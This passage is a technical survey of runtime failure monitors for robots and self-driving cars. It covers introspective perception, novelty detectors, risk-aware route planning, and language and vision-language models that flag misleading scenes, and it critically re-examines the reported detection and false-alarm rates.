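*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings, found a similar weakness. It scores each warning signal by the probability that the signal ranks a risky decision above a safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Signals from the robots' own policies scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while a check of the depth image for obstacles scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on one of the benchmarks. The robot's recent movements scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.98, but mainly because they revealed repeated contact after a first bump.

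In the drone's flight tests, at 1.5 metres per second, a score above 0.5 triggered a three-second fallback. The drone moved sideways, up or down without turning, because rotation and changes in exposure were known to upset its vision. With this monitor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes, before the pilot had to intervene. It flew less far without the monitor, and the difference was larger where the trees were denser.

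Some of the gain may come from the manoeuvre itself, since moving sideways helps a single camera judge depth. Daftry and colleagues compared flights with and without the whole system, so their results can't separate the effect of the manoeuvre from that of the alarms. They also had no stereo reference during these flights, so they could not count how many alarms were right.

The 2016 system is now mainly a starting point. Its networks follow a design from 2012, and it gives one score for each whole image. Newer systems estimate the error in each part of the image, build the detector into the robot's policy, or use vision-language models to sort the logs.

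### A week on campus

Rabiee and Biswas use predicted errors to prevent failures directly, without raising an alarm. Their SLAM program looks for the robot position that best fits all the points it has matched. Small errors count by their square, but beyond a limit they count only in proportion to their size, so a few bad matches don't dominate the result. The introspection model predicts an error c between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, and the limit for a point there becomes

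$$\theta = \frac{1-c}{1+c}\,\theta_{\max}$$

A point with c = 0 keeps the full limit, one with c = 0.5 gets a third of it, and one with c = 1 has no influence.

They tested this on a wheeled robot that covered more than 7 kilometres of a college campus in a week, indoors and outdoors, with separate drives for training and testing. The standard program lost track of the robot's position once every 357 metres on average, and the introspective version once every 621 metres. In simulated city driving, the figures were 313 and 450 metres. On KITTI, a public dataset of road driving with few difficult scenes, both versions had an average position error of 0.77%. In two simulated drives with fast turns, the introspective version lost track more often than the standard one because it had rejected unreliable points and could not find enough new ones.

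When the vision system is itself a neural network, disagreement among several trained copies can also predict its failures. Rabiee and Biswas compared this method with introspection in a simulator, using each to predict which pixels had a depth error above 1 metre. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right. Three copies scored 0.72 and introspection 0.69. In a neighbourhood new to both methods, they scored 0.72 and 0.65. (A method that predicted almost no failures scored 0.49, so the scores appear to be averages over failures and non-failures.) Introspection gave better probabilities and took 17 milliseconds per image instead of 245. Its main advantages are therefore speed and its ability to monitor vision systems that are not neural networks.

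A monitor that looks at the same image as the network it checks may go wrong along with it. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the monitor has an easier task, since it can learn to recognise that a picture is too dark for any network to estimate depth well. This is a good answer for errors caused by missing information, but a weaker one for objects that neither network was trained on.

### When to trust a learned predictor

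Richter and Roy gave their robot a second way to drive in unfamiliar scenes. Their early planner, described in *Towards high-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments* (Richter and Roy, 2015), used a learned function to estimate the probability of a future collision from the current map and the planned path. This let a robot drive fast wherever the estimated risk was low.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a later system in which an autoencoder first checked whether each input was familiar. The robot relied on its neural network if the input was familiar and otherwise reverted to a cautious behaviour that needed no training. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. Elsewhere it drove cautiously and collected data for further training. An alarm only makes the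 robot ignore the network's prediction, so a false alarm slows the robot somewhat but doesn't stop it.

An autoencoder compares whole images, however, so it can raise an alarm over details that have nothing to do with driving. In *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via task-aware generative uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues match an unfamiliar image to the familiar ones it might correspond to and predict collisions for each. Uncertainty rises only if the predictions differ, so a change in an irrelevant part of the image has little effect. On simulated and real data, this improved the trade-off between driving autonomously and avoiding crashes for four standard kinds of network.

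Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) also report in *InFeR* that autoencoder detectors are often too conservative, and they build the detector into the robot's navigation policy. They retrain the policy on 30 hours of successful human-guided driving and add a step that compresses each image into a short code. A penalty during training discourages the code from holding more than steering requires and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. A code far from that distribution signals an unfamiliar image, and a conformal band sets the alarm threshold. A heat map shows which part of the image caused the alarm. If the cause is on one side, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise it retraces its recent movements, and after several failed attempts it asks for help.

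A four-legged robot using this system completed a 300-metre route through buildings and outdoors without intervention. The method needs no recorded failures, but like other novelty detectors, it may miss failures in familiar situations.

### Choosing a route by its risk

A robot that can predict failures can also plan around them. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, split the chance of failure into two parts:

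$$p(f \mid z) = \int p(f \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid z)\, d\phi$$

Here z is the image, φ describes the errors the vision system may make on it, and f is a failure of the robot, such as colliding or getting stuck. The integral adds up the chance of failure over all possible errors, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a shiny floor gives an 80% chance that the vision system sees an obstacle that isn't there. The robot gets stuck in 12% of cases with this error and in 2% of cases without it. Its total risk of getting stuck is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.10, or 10%.

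Suppose the route across this floor takes 60 seconds, with a 10% risk of getting stuck, which adds 300 seconds. The average time is 60 + 0.10 × 300 = 90 seconds. A detour that takes 80 seconds with a 1% risk averages 83 seconds, so the robot should take the detour. The shorter route would be better if its risk were below about 7.7%, so a robot whose predictor estimated 7% instead of 10% would choose the wrong route.

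Splitting the risk makes better use of scarce data. Perception errors are common, so the robot can learn to predict them from a depth camera's labels. Failures of the whole robot are rare, and their labels come from the moments when a human operator intervened. If the introspection model flagged part of an image within a fixed time before an intervention, the program links that part to the failure. This rule is crude, because not everything the robot saw just before getting stuck contributed to the failure. Even so, the split approach did much better in a new environment than a single network trained to predict failures directly from images, though the two did about equally well in the environment where they were trained.

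The robot also updates its risk estimate each time it travels a stretch of the route. It multiplies its current odds by the odds suggested by the new image, then divides by the odds it started with. If the starting risk is 1% and two passes each suggest 10%, the estimate is 10% after the first pass and 55% after the second. The rule treats the passes as independent evidence, but two views of the same shiny floor are not independent, so the estimate can rise too quickly.

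Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each stretch of a route and so has to fail somewhere before it avoids the place. They tested both planners in places that were new to the robot:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with predicted failures | Completed with counted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Whole floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |
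| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The real robot completed all 31 tasks with the new planner, but a robot with a true failure rate of 9% would do that about one time in 20. There were also only a few kinds of hazard, mainly reflective surfaces and obstacles without visible texture.

### Errors missing from the logs

Field logs include conditions that engineers might not think to list. The SLAM model of Rabiee and Biswas learned on its own that shadows, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians make image points unreliable. But a model trained on logs can learn only from errors that have already occurred. In the simulated town, most of the wrong predictions by Rabiee and colleagues' system involved sources of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

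Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, turn logged failures into written descriptions to make them more widely useful. A program picks out the images around each failure where the scene changes noticeably. A vision-language model generates an explanation of what went wrong, and a language model groups the explanations into types, such as thin protruding objects or collisions caused by following too closely. A runtime monitor then uses the list of types and the latest images to estimate whether a failure is likely.

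The tests used videos of car crashes and near misses, and a simulated indoor robot. The table gives F1 scores in percent. "Familiar" cases come from the same source as the logged failures, and "new" cases come from another video collection or another building.

| Monitor | Crash videos, familiar | Crash videos, new | Robot, familiar | Robot, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
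| Language model looking for anomalies | 12.3 | 49.7 | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Language model without the failure types | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Language model with the failure types | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

The trained classifiers did well on familiar cases but far worse on new ones. The written failure types helped in all four tests, probably because a description such as "glass door" applies in any building. The score of 50 in the new building is still poor, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 67 if half of the cases were failures. On the crash videos, the warnings came 0.61 seconds ahead on average, and a car at 80 miles per hour travels about 22 metres in that time.

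The explanations are not always right. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to compare them with expert explanations of failed robot tasks, and 76% matched for simulated failures and 57% for real ones. Newer models would probably do better than the 2025 ones they used. *F4R* (2026) presents a way for robot arms to improve from failed attempts. Its method makes a similar diagnosis but also identifies the earliest image in which the failure is visible.

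Engineers can also use logs to decide where to collect more data. Gupta and colleagues gathered 40,000 extra training samples in places that resembled the indoor robot's known failures, such as blank walls and thin objects. After further training, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples collected evenly, the rate fell only to 34%.

These results come from substitutes for real deployment logs. The indoor robot was simulated, and people drove the cars in the crash videos. Gupta and colleagues used those videos because no failure logs from self-driving cars are publicly available.

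## Simulator tests of a language model reading scene descriptions

A monitor trained on logs can't learn about a scene that no robot has recorded, such as a truck loaded with traffic lights. Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that needs no failure records. It describes each scene in words and asks a language model whether anything in it could mislead the robot. In 2023 they tested it in simulation on a self-driving car and a robot arm. It flagged nearly all the scenes they had designed to mislead the car, but its alarms hardly predicted when the arm would fail.

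### From camera image to verdict

The monitor runs alongside the robot's software and has no access to its inner workings. In the driving test, it processed a camera image every half second.

An object detector first turned the image into a scene description. Most object detectors can report only a fixed list of categories, but Elhafsi and colleagues used OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector that searches an image for whatever phrases an engineer supplies. It computes an embedding for each phrase and each region of the image, and reports a phrase wherever the two embeddings are similar enough. The researchers listed many objects, from types of vehicle to scenery, and combined them with descriptions such as "near the road" and "on the bridge". Combining 50 objects with 6 descriptions gives 300 phrases, so engineers don't have to think of every odd combination themselves.

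A program then inserted the description into a fixed prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt described the monitor's job as finding anything that could make the vehicle act unsafely, act unpredictably or break traffic rules. It also included a worked example in which the vehicle sees a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. The example contains answers to four questions about each object, followed by the object's classification. The cyclist and the car are normal, but the balloon is an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green light, and one anomalous object is enough to classify the whole scene as anomalous.

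The language model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which continues a given text. The prompt ended with the new scene description, so the natural continuation was an analysis in the same form as the example. Making a model write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting.

Suppose the description lists a car on the road and a traffic light on a truck. The answers below for the car paraphrase the prompt's example, and the answers for the light are what a careful reader might write.

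| Question | Car on the road | Traffic light on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Is this common while driving? | Yes | No, lights usually stand at junctions |
| Can it influence the vehicle? | Yes, the vehicle must avoid it | Yes, the vehicle may take it for a working signal |
| Can the vehicle drive safely near it? | Yes | Not if the vehicle obeys the light |
| Can it cause unsafe manoeuvres? | No | Yes, the vehicle could stop on a highway |
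| Classification | Normal | Anomaly |

In the simulated truck scene, the model recognised that the truck was transporting the traffic light and that the light was not in its usual position. The model would probably have classified the scene as normal if the detector had reported only a traffic light, without the words "on a truck".

### Sixty-nine simulated drives

The researchers staged 69 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic scenery. Ten had an ordinary stop sign and ten had an ordinary traffic light. Sixteen had a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, and 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15, an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train was in the next lane.

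The car followed hand-written rules that made it stop at every stop sign and obey every traffic light its object detector reported. It judged a light's colour by whether red, yellow or green pixels were most common in that part of the image. Such a car obeys a picture of a stop sign as readily as a real one. Elhafsi and colleagues report that all of the traps made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway. The rules covered only signs and lights, so it is unclear how an elephant in the next lane could have made it stop.

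They ran the monitor twice, once with the detector's own descriptions and once with descriptions corrected to match what was really in the scene.

| Episodes | Detection rate, detector's descriptions | False-alarm rate, detector's descriptions | Detection rate, corrected descriptions | False-alarm rate, corrected descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | – | 9% | – | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic light | – | 46% | – | 15% |
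| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 14% | 100% | 4% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| Strange object | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 92% | 22% | 100% | 8% |

Using the detector's descriptions, the monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies. The 50 anomalies came from 49 episodes because the researchers counted each separate period in which an anomaly was in view. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 22% of the 1,585 checks with no anomaly in view, or about 350 times in 13 minutes of driving at two checks a second. Nearly two thirds of the false alarms came from the ten episodes with ordinary traffic lights.

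A single alarm while an anomaly is in view counts as a detection, so even random alarms can produce a high detection rate. A program that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random in 22% of checks would have a 1 − 0.78¹⁰ = 92% chance of detecting an anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks. The language model's detection rate was also 92%. Elhafsi and colleagues describe the anomalies as visible for a short time but don't state how long, so we can't tell from the 92% alone whether the model did better than chance.

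The test with corrected descriptions is more convincing. The language model caught all 50 anomalies, while a program that raised random alarms in 8% of checks would catch only 57% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks.

### Errors in the descriptions and in the reasoning

Most of the monitor's mistakes came from its object detector, OWL-ViT. The detector had learned from real photographs, and CARLA's images look different, so it sometimes misnamed objects or reported ones that weren't there. It often added "on a billboard" when there was no billboard, so an ordinary stop sign could be described as a picture of one. The language model then raised an alarm, which was appropriate given the description it received. Correcting the descriptions removed nearly two thirds of the false alarms.

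Sinha and colleagues found the same problem when they reused the stop-sign and traffic-light scenes in 2024. Their embedding-based score reached at most about 70% accuracy with OWL-ViT's raw descriptions, but 94% with corrected ones.

These corrected descriptions also make the monitor's task much easier. A person or a detector must recognize that the stop sign is part of a billboard before the language model can reason about it, and a description that includes this detail almost states the answer. The 100% detection rate is therefore best read as an upper limit, for a car whose detector always reports the relevant relations between objects.

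The language model also made its own mistakes. In one scene it raised an alarm about "a building by the road" because the building could block the vehicle's view, although it treated such buildings as normal in other scenes. In another, the description correctly mentioned an image of a stop sign on a billboard, but the model classified this as normal because a self-driving car should recognise and obey stop signs. When the researchers reordered the items in these two descriptions, both verdicts flipped. Elhafsi and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor this sensitive to order needs some form of calibration.

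Ambiguous wording caused errors too. The model took "house on the sidewalk" to mean a house standing on the pavement and obstructing the road.

The researchers noticed that the model's justifications often closely copied the reasoning in the prompt's worked example. When they removed the example, the answers became more inventive but less relevant and less reliable. The example is about a false traffic signal, which may partly explain why the model so often raised false alarms at ordinary traffic lights, though the researchers didn't test this. Even with corrected descriptions, it did so in 15% of checks at these lights, its highest false-alarm rate in that test.

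### Comparison with two classical detectors

Elhafsi and colleagues compared their monitor with two detectors that use no language. They attached both to DETR, an object detector that performed about as well as the one that steered the car.

SCOD measures how uncertain a trained network is about its answer. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but many slightly different sets of weights would usually fit the training data about equally well. SCOD first examines the training data to find which changes to the weights would make little difference there. For a new image, it then estimates how much those changes would alter the network's answer.

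For example, suppose the network is a straight line fitted to points between 0 and 1, and the lines y = x and y = 1.2x fit almost equally well. Their predictions differ by only 0.1 at x = 0.5 but by 2 at x = 10, so the training data leave the prediction at x = 10 highly uncertain. Comparing several trained copies of a network works on a similar principle, but SCOD needs only one copy.

The Mahalanobis detector instead measures how unusual an image looks. It takes the numbers that the object detector computes from the image, called features, and compares them with the features of images from ordinary drives. For a single bell-shaped distribution, the distance is

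$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where x is the list of features, μ is their average over ordinary images, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If the features are unrelated, the formula divides each feature's departure from the average by its standard deviation and then combines the results. For example, suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has a standard deviation of 10. An image that is 6 above average on the first and 10 above average on the second is 3 and 1 standard deviations away, so its distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The researchers fitted a mixture of several such distributions, so an image counts as unusual if it is unlikely under the whole mixture.

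They set each detector's threshold so that 5% of checks in the ordinary episodes raised an alarm. The false-alarm rates below are higher because they also include the parts of the other episodes where no anomaly was in view.

| Monitor | Stop sign on a billboard | Traffic light on a truck | Strange object | All anomalies | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
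| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

The comparison with SCOD is not quite fair, because SCOD would have caught more anomalies at the language model's higher false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate as the language model and benefited from the same lenient counting rule, but it caught only about half as many anomalies, so the counting rule can't explain the language model's whole lead.

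SCOD and the Mahalanobis detector missed most of the billboards because nothing in the images was wrong or strange. SCOD did better on the truck scenes because the car's detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, so many of those scenes also contained a perception error that SCOD could pick up. The Mahalanobis detector did better on the elephants, boats and airplanes, probably helped by their cartoonish look.

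### Catching ordinary perception errors

Elhafsi and colleagues then reversed the task. Using only the ordinary episodes, they tested how well each monitor could tell when the object detector had made a mistake, such as misclassifying an object or drawing a wrong box around it. This time they set the thresholds of SCOD and the Mahalanobis detector to give false alarms in roughly half the cases.

| Monitor | Perception errors caught | False-alarm rate |
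|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 55% |

A monitor that raises alarms at random catches a share of errors equal to its false-alarm rate. SCOD caught a much larger share than that. The language model caught a far smaller one, raising alarms much more often when the object detector was right than when it was wrong. The researchers say the Mahalanobis detector had some ability to find perception errors, but by this measure it also did worse than chance.

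The language model's poor result is unsurprising because it receives neither the image nor the output of the car's own detector. Its only input is text from a different detector, and that text contains no sign of what the car got wrong.

These results suggest that the methods complement each other. SCOD can warn when the car's perception is uncertain, and a language model can warn when perception is correct but the scene is misleading. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend studying such combinations but didn't build one. With the settings in the driving test, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever SCOD or the language model did could give false alarms in up to 29% of checks. SCOD alone had a false-alarm rate of 46% when set to catch 80% of perception errors. A combination would therefore need components with far fewer false alarms.

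### The robot arm

The second test used CLIPort, a policy that follows written instructions to move objects on a table. It had learned many tabletop tasks by imitating demonstrations. A simulated arm had to put two blocks of one colour into bowls of another colour.

The researchers ran 250 episodes of each of three variants. In the first, the table held only the blocks and bowls. The second added a neutral distractor, an object that looked nothing like a block or a bowl, such as a honey dipper. The third instead added a misleading object, such as a spatula with a square purple head on a table with purple blocks.

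The monitor's prompt for this task had no worked example. It included a warning that the robot might mistake similar-looking objects for blocks or bowls. The language model had to compare each object's shape and colour with those of the blocks and bowls and, as a precaution, flag any similarity. The scene descriptions came directly from the simulator, so they contained no detector errors.

The language model flagged 86% of the misleading distractors and 16% of the neutral ones. People flagged all of the misleading ones and none of the neutral ones, and an autoencoder flagged 51% of the misleading ones and 24% of the neutral ones. Ambiguous descriptions often caused the language model's judgements to differ from people's. For instance, it did not flag a light brown fedora near an orange bowl, because the two colours look alike but have different names.

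The model was therefore good at recognising what a person would find confusing. Predicting the arm's failures was a different matter, as the researchers' counts show:

| Extra object | Failures after an alarm | Failures without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 113 of 216 (52%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Neutral | 17 of 39 (44%) | 97 of 211 (46%) |
| Both together | 130 of 255 (51%) | 120 of 245 (49%) |

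The arm failed about equally often whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. With a misleading object on the table, it failed more often when the monitor raised no alarm, although 34 episodes are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The autoencoder did slightly better overall. The arm failed in 55% of the episodes the autoencoder flagged and 47% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

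The main reason is that many of the arm's failures had no visible cause. It failed about 30% of the time with no distractor, 46% with a neutral one and 54% with a misleading one. Some failures were the kind the monitor was meant to detect, as when the arm mistook the purple spatula for a block. In others, the arm repeatedly reached for empty parts of the table, sometimes even with no distractor present.

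A better language model would not have solved this problem. Even a monitor that matched human judgement perfectly, flagging every misleading object and no neutral one, would have done only slightly better than guessing. In the 500 episodes with a distractor, it would have caught 136 of the 250 failures (54%) and raised false alarms in 114 of the 250 successes (46%).

### What the model doesn't know about the robot

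Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that their monitor agrees well with human intuition but isn't grounded in what the particular robot can and can't do. The language model learned from human writing, so it can identify what tends to confuse people, but its only information about this robot's weaknesses is what engineers put in the prompt. An engineer who writes that the arm may confuse similar-looking objects has guessed at one weakness and left out the others. The prompt also becomes outdated whenever the robot's software changes.

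This explains why the two tests turned out so differently. The researchers wrote the car's driving rules, and a person who knows that the car obeys every traffic light it detects can easily see which scenes will trick it. CLIPort has no hand-written rules, and its mistakes often don't resemble human ones.

Even for the car, the monitor judges only the scene and ignores the vehicle's action, which Adejumo and colleagues take into account.

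Elhafsi and colleagues suggest training the language model further on data from the particular robot, or letting it reason about the robot's state and actions as well as its surroundings. Gupta and colleagues' lists of failure types, drawn from a robot's logs, can supply some of this knowledge about the robot.

### Tests with later models

Newer models have long since replaced the language model in these experiments, so its odd remarks about buildings are weak evidence of how a current model would reason. Later studies show which of the problems remained with newer models.

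Sinha and colleagues ran GPT-4 on text descriptions of the stop-sign and traffic-light scenes. It detected 74% of the anomalies with a 19% false-alarm rate. An older GPT-3 model that wrote out its reasoning detected 89% with a 26% false-alarm rate. GPT-4 apparently answered without written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model was worse. A faster method that compares embeddings did better than both, though it had the advantage of corrected descriptions.

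In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) moved the same pipeline from the simulator to real images. They collected 12 scenes that had reportedly caused failures in automated vehicles, including a truck with inactive traffic lights, salt lines that looked like lane markings, and a traffic officer whose gestures a car couldn't interpret. OWL-ViT described each scene, and four openly available language models gave their confidence that it was anomalous.

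The four models often disagreed, although they all read the same text. For the truck with traffic lights, two gave a confidence of 85%, one gave 60%, and the largest gave 18%. For a car whose rear window showed a picture of cyclists, one model gave 90% and the other three gave 10% or less.

Two features of this study make it hard to judge the method. All 12 scenes were anomalies, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and a model that called every scene an anomaly would have scored perfectly. The detector's list of phrases was also made after the fact and contained the anomalies themselves, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the test can't show whether the monitor would notice an anomaly that no engineer had thought of. Elhafsi and colleagues at least built their phrases by combining general objects and places.

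The most recent evidence on perfect descriptions comes from laboratory scenes. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a scene contained a hazard, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. It used 1,207 generated images, about 37% of which showed a hazard. Each image had a scene graph, a structured text that lists the objects, their condition and how they relate to each other. The table gives F1 scores. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score about 0.54.

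| Model | Image only | Image, after writing its own scene graph | Correct scene graph only | Image and correct scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

All three models did best with the correct text alone, and adding the image made them slightly worse. In the driving test three years earlier, correcting the descriptions had likewise removed most of the errors. Models from late 2025 still reasoned better about scenes described in words than about scenes they had to interpret from images. When the models wrote their own scene graph first, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved.

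The comparison unfairly favored the text, however, because Chakraborty and colleagues generated the images from the scene graphs. The text was therefore complete, while an image could lose details. They also used Gemini 3 Pro to remove images that didn't match their descriptions well enough, which probably raised its own image-only score by removing images it misread. And unlike a laboratory hazard, a robot's failure depends on the robot as well as the scene.

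*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* presents a method in which a vision-language model describes a road scene in four layers (the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment), then judges the scene from both the descriptions and the image. This was substantially more reliable than an unstructured prompt. Keeping the image reduces the risk that a poor description hides something important, but the method adds no knowledge about the particular car.

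Much newer models still have trouble because they lack this knowledge. *DreamAvoid* (2026) reports a small trial in which a real robot had to plug in a charger, a task where a tiny deviation can cause a collision. The robot failed in 22 of the 40 recorded episodes. The researchers gave Gemini 3.6 Flash some examples and the robot's next planned movements as numbers, and asked whether the movements would lead to failure. The model identified all 22 failures, but only because it predicted failure almost every time.

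According to *DreamAvoid*, the model understood the task's goal but couldn't connect the numbers to their physical consequences. The paper proposes generating images of what the planned movements would lead to, so that the model can look for a misaligned plug instead of reading coordinates.

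## Image and video tests of models that look at the scene directly

Most of the mistakes in the simulated driving test came from the object detector's descriptions. A vision-language model takes the camera image directly, so it doesn't need an object detector or a list of phrases that engineers think of in advance.

In such a model, a vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into an embedding. A second, smaller network converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the patches and the words of the prompt as one sequence. The patches can preserve details that a text description leaves out, such as the straps holding a traffic light to a truck. A series of video frames also shows motion.

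A vision-language model's misreading of an image is much harder to trace than an error in a system that uses a written scene description. When Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor raised a false alarm, they could read its description and see whether the detector or the language model was at fault. Images also take more computation. In one set-up that Adejumo and colleagues tested, a five-second clip took up about 11,700 units of input, while a scene description takes perhaps a few hundred.

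### Running the model on board

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a vision-language model can run fast enough to monitor a car. In the proposed design, the model checks the front camera once or twice a second alongside the car's main software and triggers a fallback when it finds an anomaly. The team used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model with 7 billion weights and extra training on robotics data. For video, each check covers five frames from a five-second window, and the model answers "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown".

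Without optimisation, the model needed about 25 seconds per image. Runwal and colleagues cut this to about half a second by using a more efficient attention program, very short answers and quantization. Attention is the step that relates every part of the input to every other part, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which saves useful memory on a car's computer.

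Quantization rounds the model's weights, which can make it less accurate. Runwal and colleagues compared three formats on 224 clips like those UK learner drivers use to practise spotting hazards. The false-alarm rates below come from their counts of 66 cases with a hazard and 180 without.

| Format | Bits per weight | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 77.3% | 46.7% | 0.485 s |
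| INT8 | 8 | 75.8% | 45.0% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 4 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 0.436 s |

In the NF4 format, the model missed 59 of the 66 hazards. It raised alarms about as often when there was no hazard as when there was one, so its alarms were practically useless. NF4 still had the highest overall accuracy, 68.7% against 59.8% for BF16, because most cases were normal and the model nearly always answered "Normal".

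This problem did not appear in tests on still images. On photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, NF4 found 47.0% of the damaged roads and INT8 found 45.1%, and NF4 was also faster. An engineer who chose NF4 from that test would have installed a monitor whose output on video arrives on time and in the right form but misses nearly everything. Runwal and colleagues put this silent failure in the car industry's strictest risk class and rule out NF4 for video.

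Engineers therefore have to test the exact compressed version of an onboard monitor on the kind of input it will receive in the car, because results for the uncompressed model don't carry over. This applies to Runwal and colleagues' own system, because they credit the half-second figure to a different 4-bit format, NVFP4, which their accuracy tests don't include. Compression wasn't necessary for speed on their powerful desktop graphics card, where BF16 was only 0.05 seconds slower than NF4, but a car's computer may not have enough memory for BF16.

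Even BF16 raised an alarm in nearly half of the normal cases, and only 37.8% of its alarms were right. Runwal and colleagues set targets of 90% for the detection rate and 80% for the share of alarms that are right, so BF16 fell far short of the second target. They count that target as met because 82.8% of NF4's alarms on the road photographs were right. But 79% of those photographs showed damage, so random alarms would have been right 79% of the time.

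They suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If successive checks were independent, requiring three would cut BF16's false-alarm rate from 47% to 10%, but also its detection rate from 77% to 46%.

The clips show hazards that a human driver should notice, so the test measures hazard recognition, not whether a particular car's software would have failed. Runwal and colleagues built the monitor because of semantic anomalies such as misread traffic signals, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested it on these.

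### Comparing the car's behaviour with the scene

Adejumo and colleagues do take the car's behaviour into account. They wrote 112 scenarios, 42 based on documented incidents such as robotaxis interfering with firefighters, and 70 extrapolated from the same kinds of mistake. Each scenario puts a familiar object outside its usual context and specifies one proper and one improper response.

In some scenarios the car reacts needlessly, for example by braking for the brake lights of a car in a video advertisement. In others it ignores a real hazard that looks unusual, for example by driving over a charged fire hose because its software classifies the hose as debris.

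The video generator Cosmos 3 produced separate clips of the proper and improper responses, most of them five seconds long. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios, 110 with an improper response and 125 with a proper one.

In the first of the monitor's two steps, a vision-language model (Qwen3.8-27B) receives 2.5 seconds of video, ending 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, and chooses whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. Adejumo and colleagues withhold the ending because a model can otherwise copy its answer from what the car did. InternVL3.5, one of the rejected models, chose the right action in 22 of 72 clips when it had only the early part and in 39 when it had the whole clip.

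In step two, the model receives a sentence describing the car's motion, for example that it slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop, and compares it with the required action. A required "stop" is compatible with stopping or waiting, and a required "wait" only with waiting. A required "continue" or "slow" is compatible with either continuing or slowing, so the monitor can't flag a car that keeps its speed when it should have slowed down.

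With the same rule, 67 of 80 verdicts were right when a sentence described the motion, and 54 of 80 were right when speed and heading were given as raw numbers. *DreamAvoid* found a similar difficulty with a robot arm's planned movements.

The baseline was the same model giving a verdict directly from the video.

| Method | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one step | 74.5% | 53.6% | 7.2% |
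| Two steps, fixed cutoff | 83.0% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| Two steps, hand-marked decision times | 82.1% | 76.4% | 12.8% |

The two-step method with the fixed cutoff caught 26 more improper responses than the baseline and raised 6 more false alarms. In the variant with hand-marked decision times, the early window in each clip ended at the marked time, when the car had to decide. Adejumo and colleagues report that the monitor in this variant caught 65 of 70 needless reactions (0.929) but only 19 of 40 ignored hazards (0.475), which are usually the more dangerous mistake.

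The prompt may explain part of this gap. Adejumo and colleagues told the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which is the main difficulty in the billboard scenes but doesn't help with a fire hose. They chose this instruction from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips, so the reported accuracy is probably too high, and they say the gain needs to be confirmed on new scenarios.

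The result also depends on which scenarios are in the test. Half of the variant's 42 errors came from one family of clips showing a mural. In that family, the variant was right in 10 of 31 cases and the baseline in 19. On all other clips, the variant was right 90% of the time and the baseline 76%.

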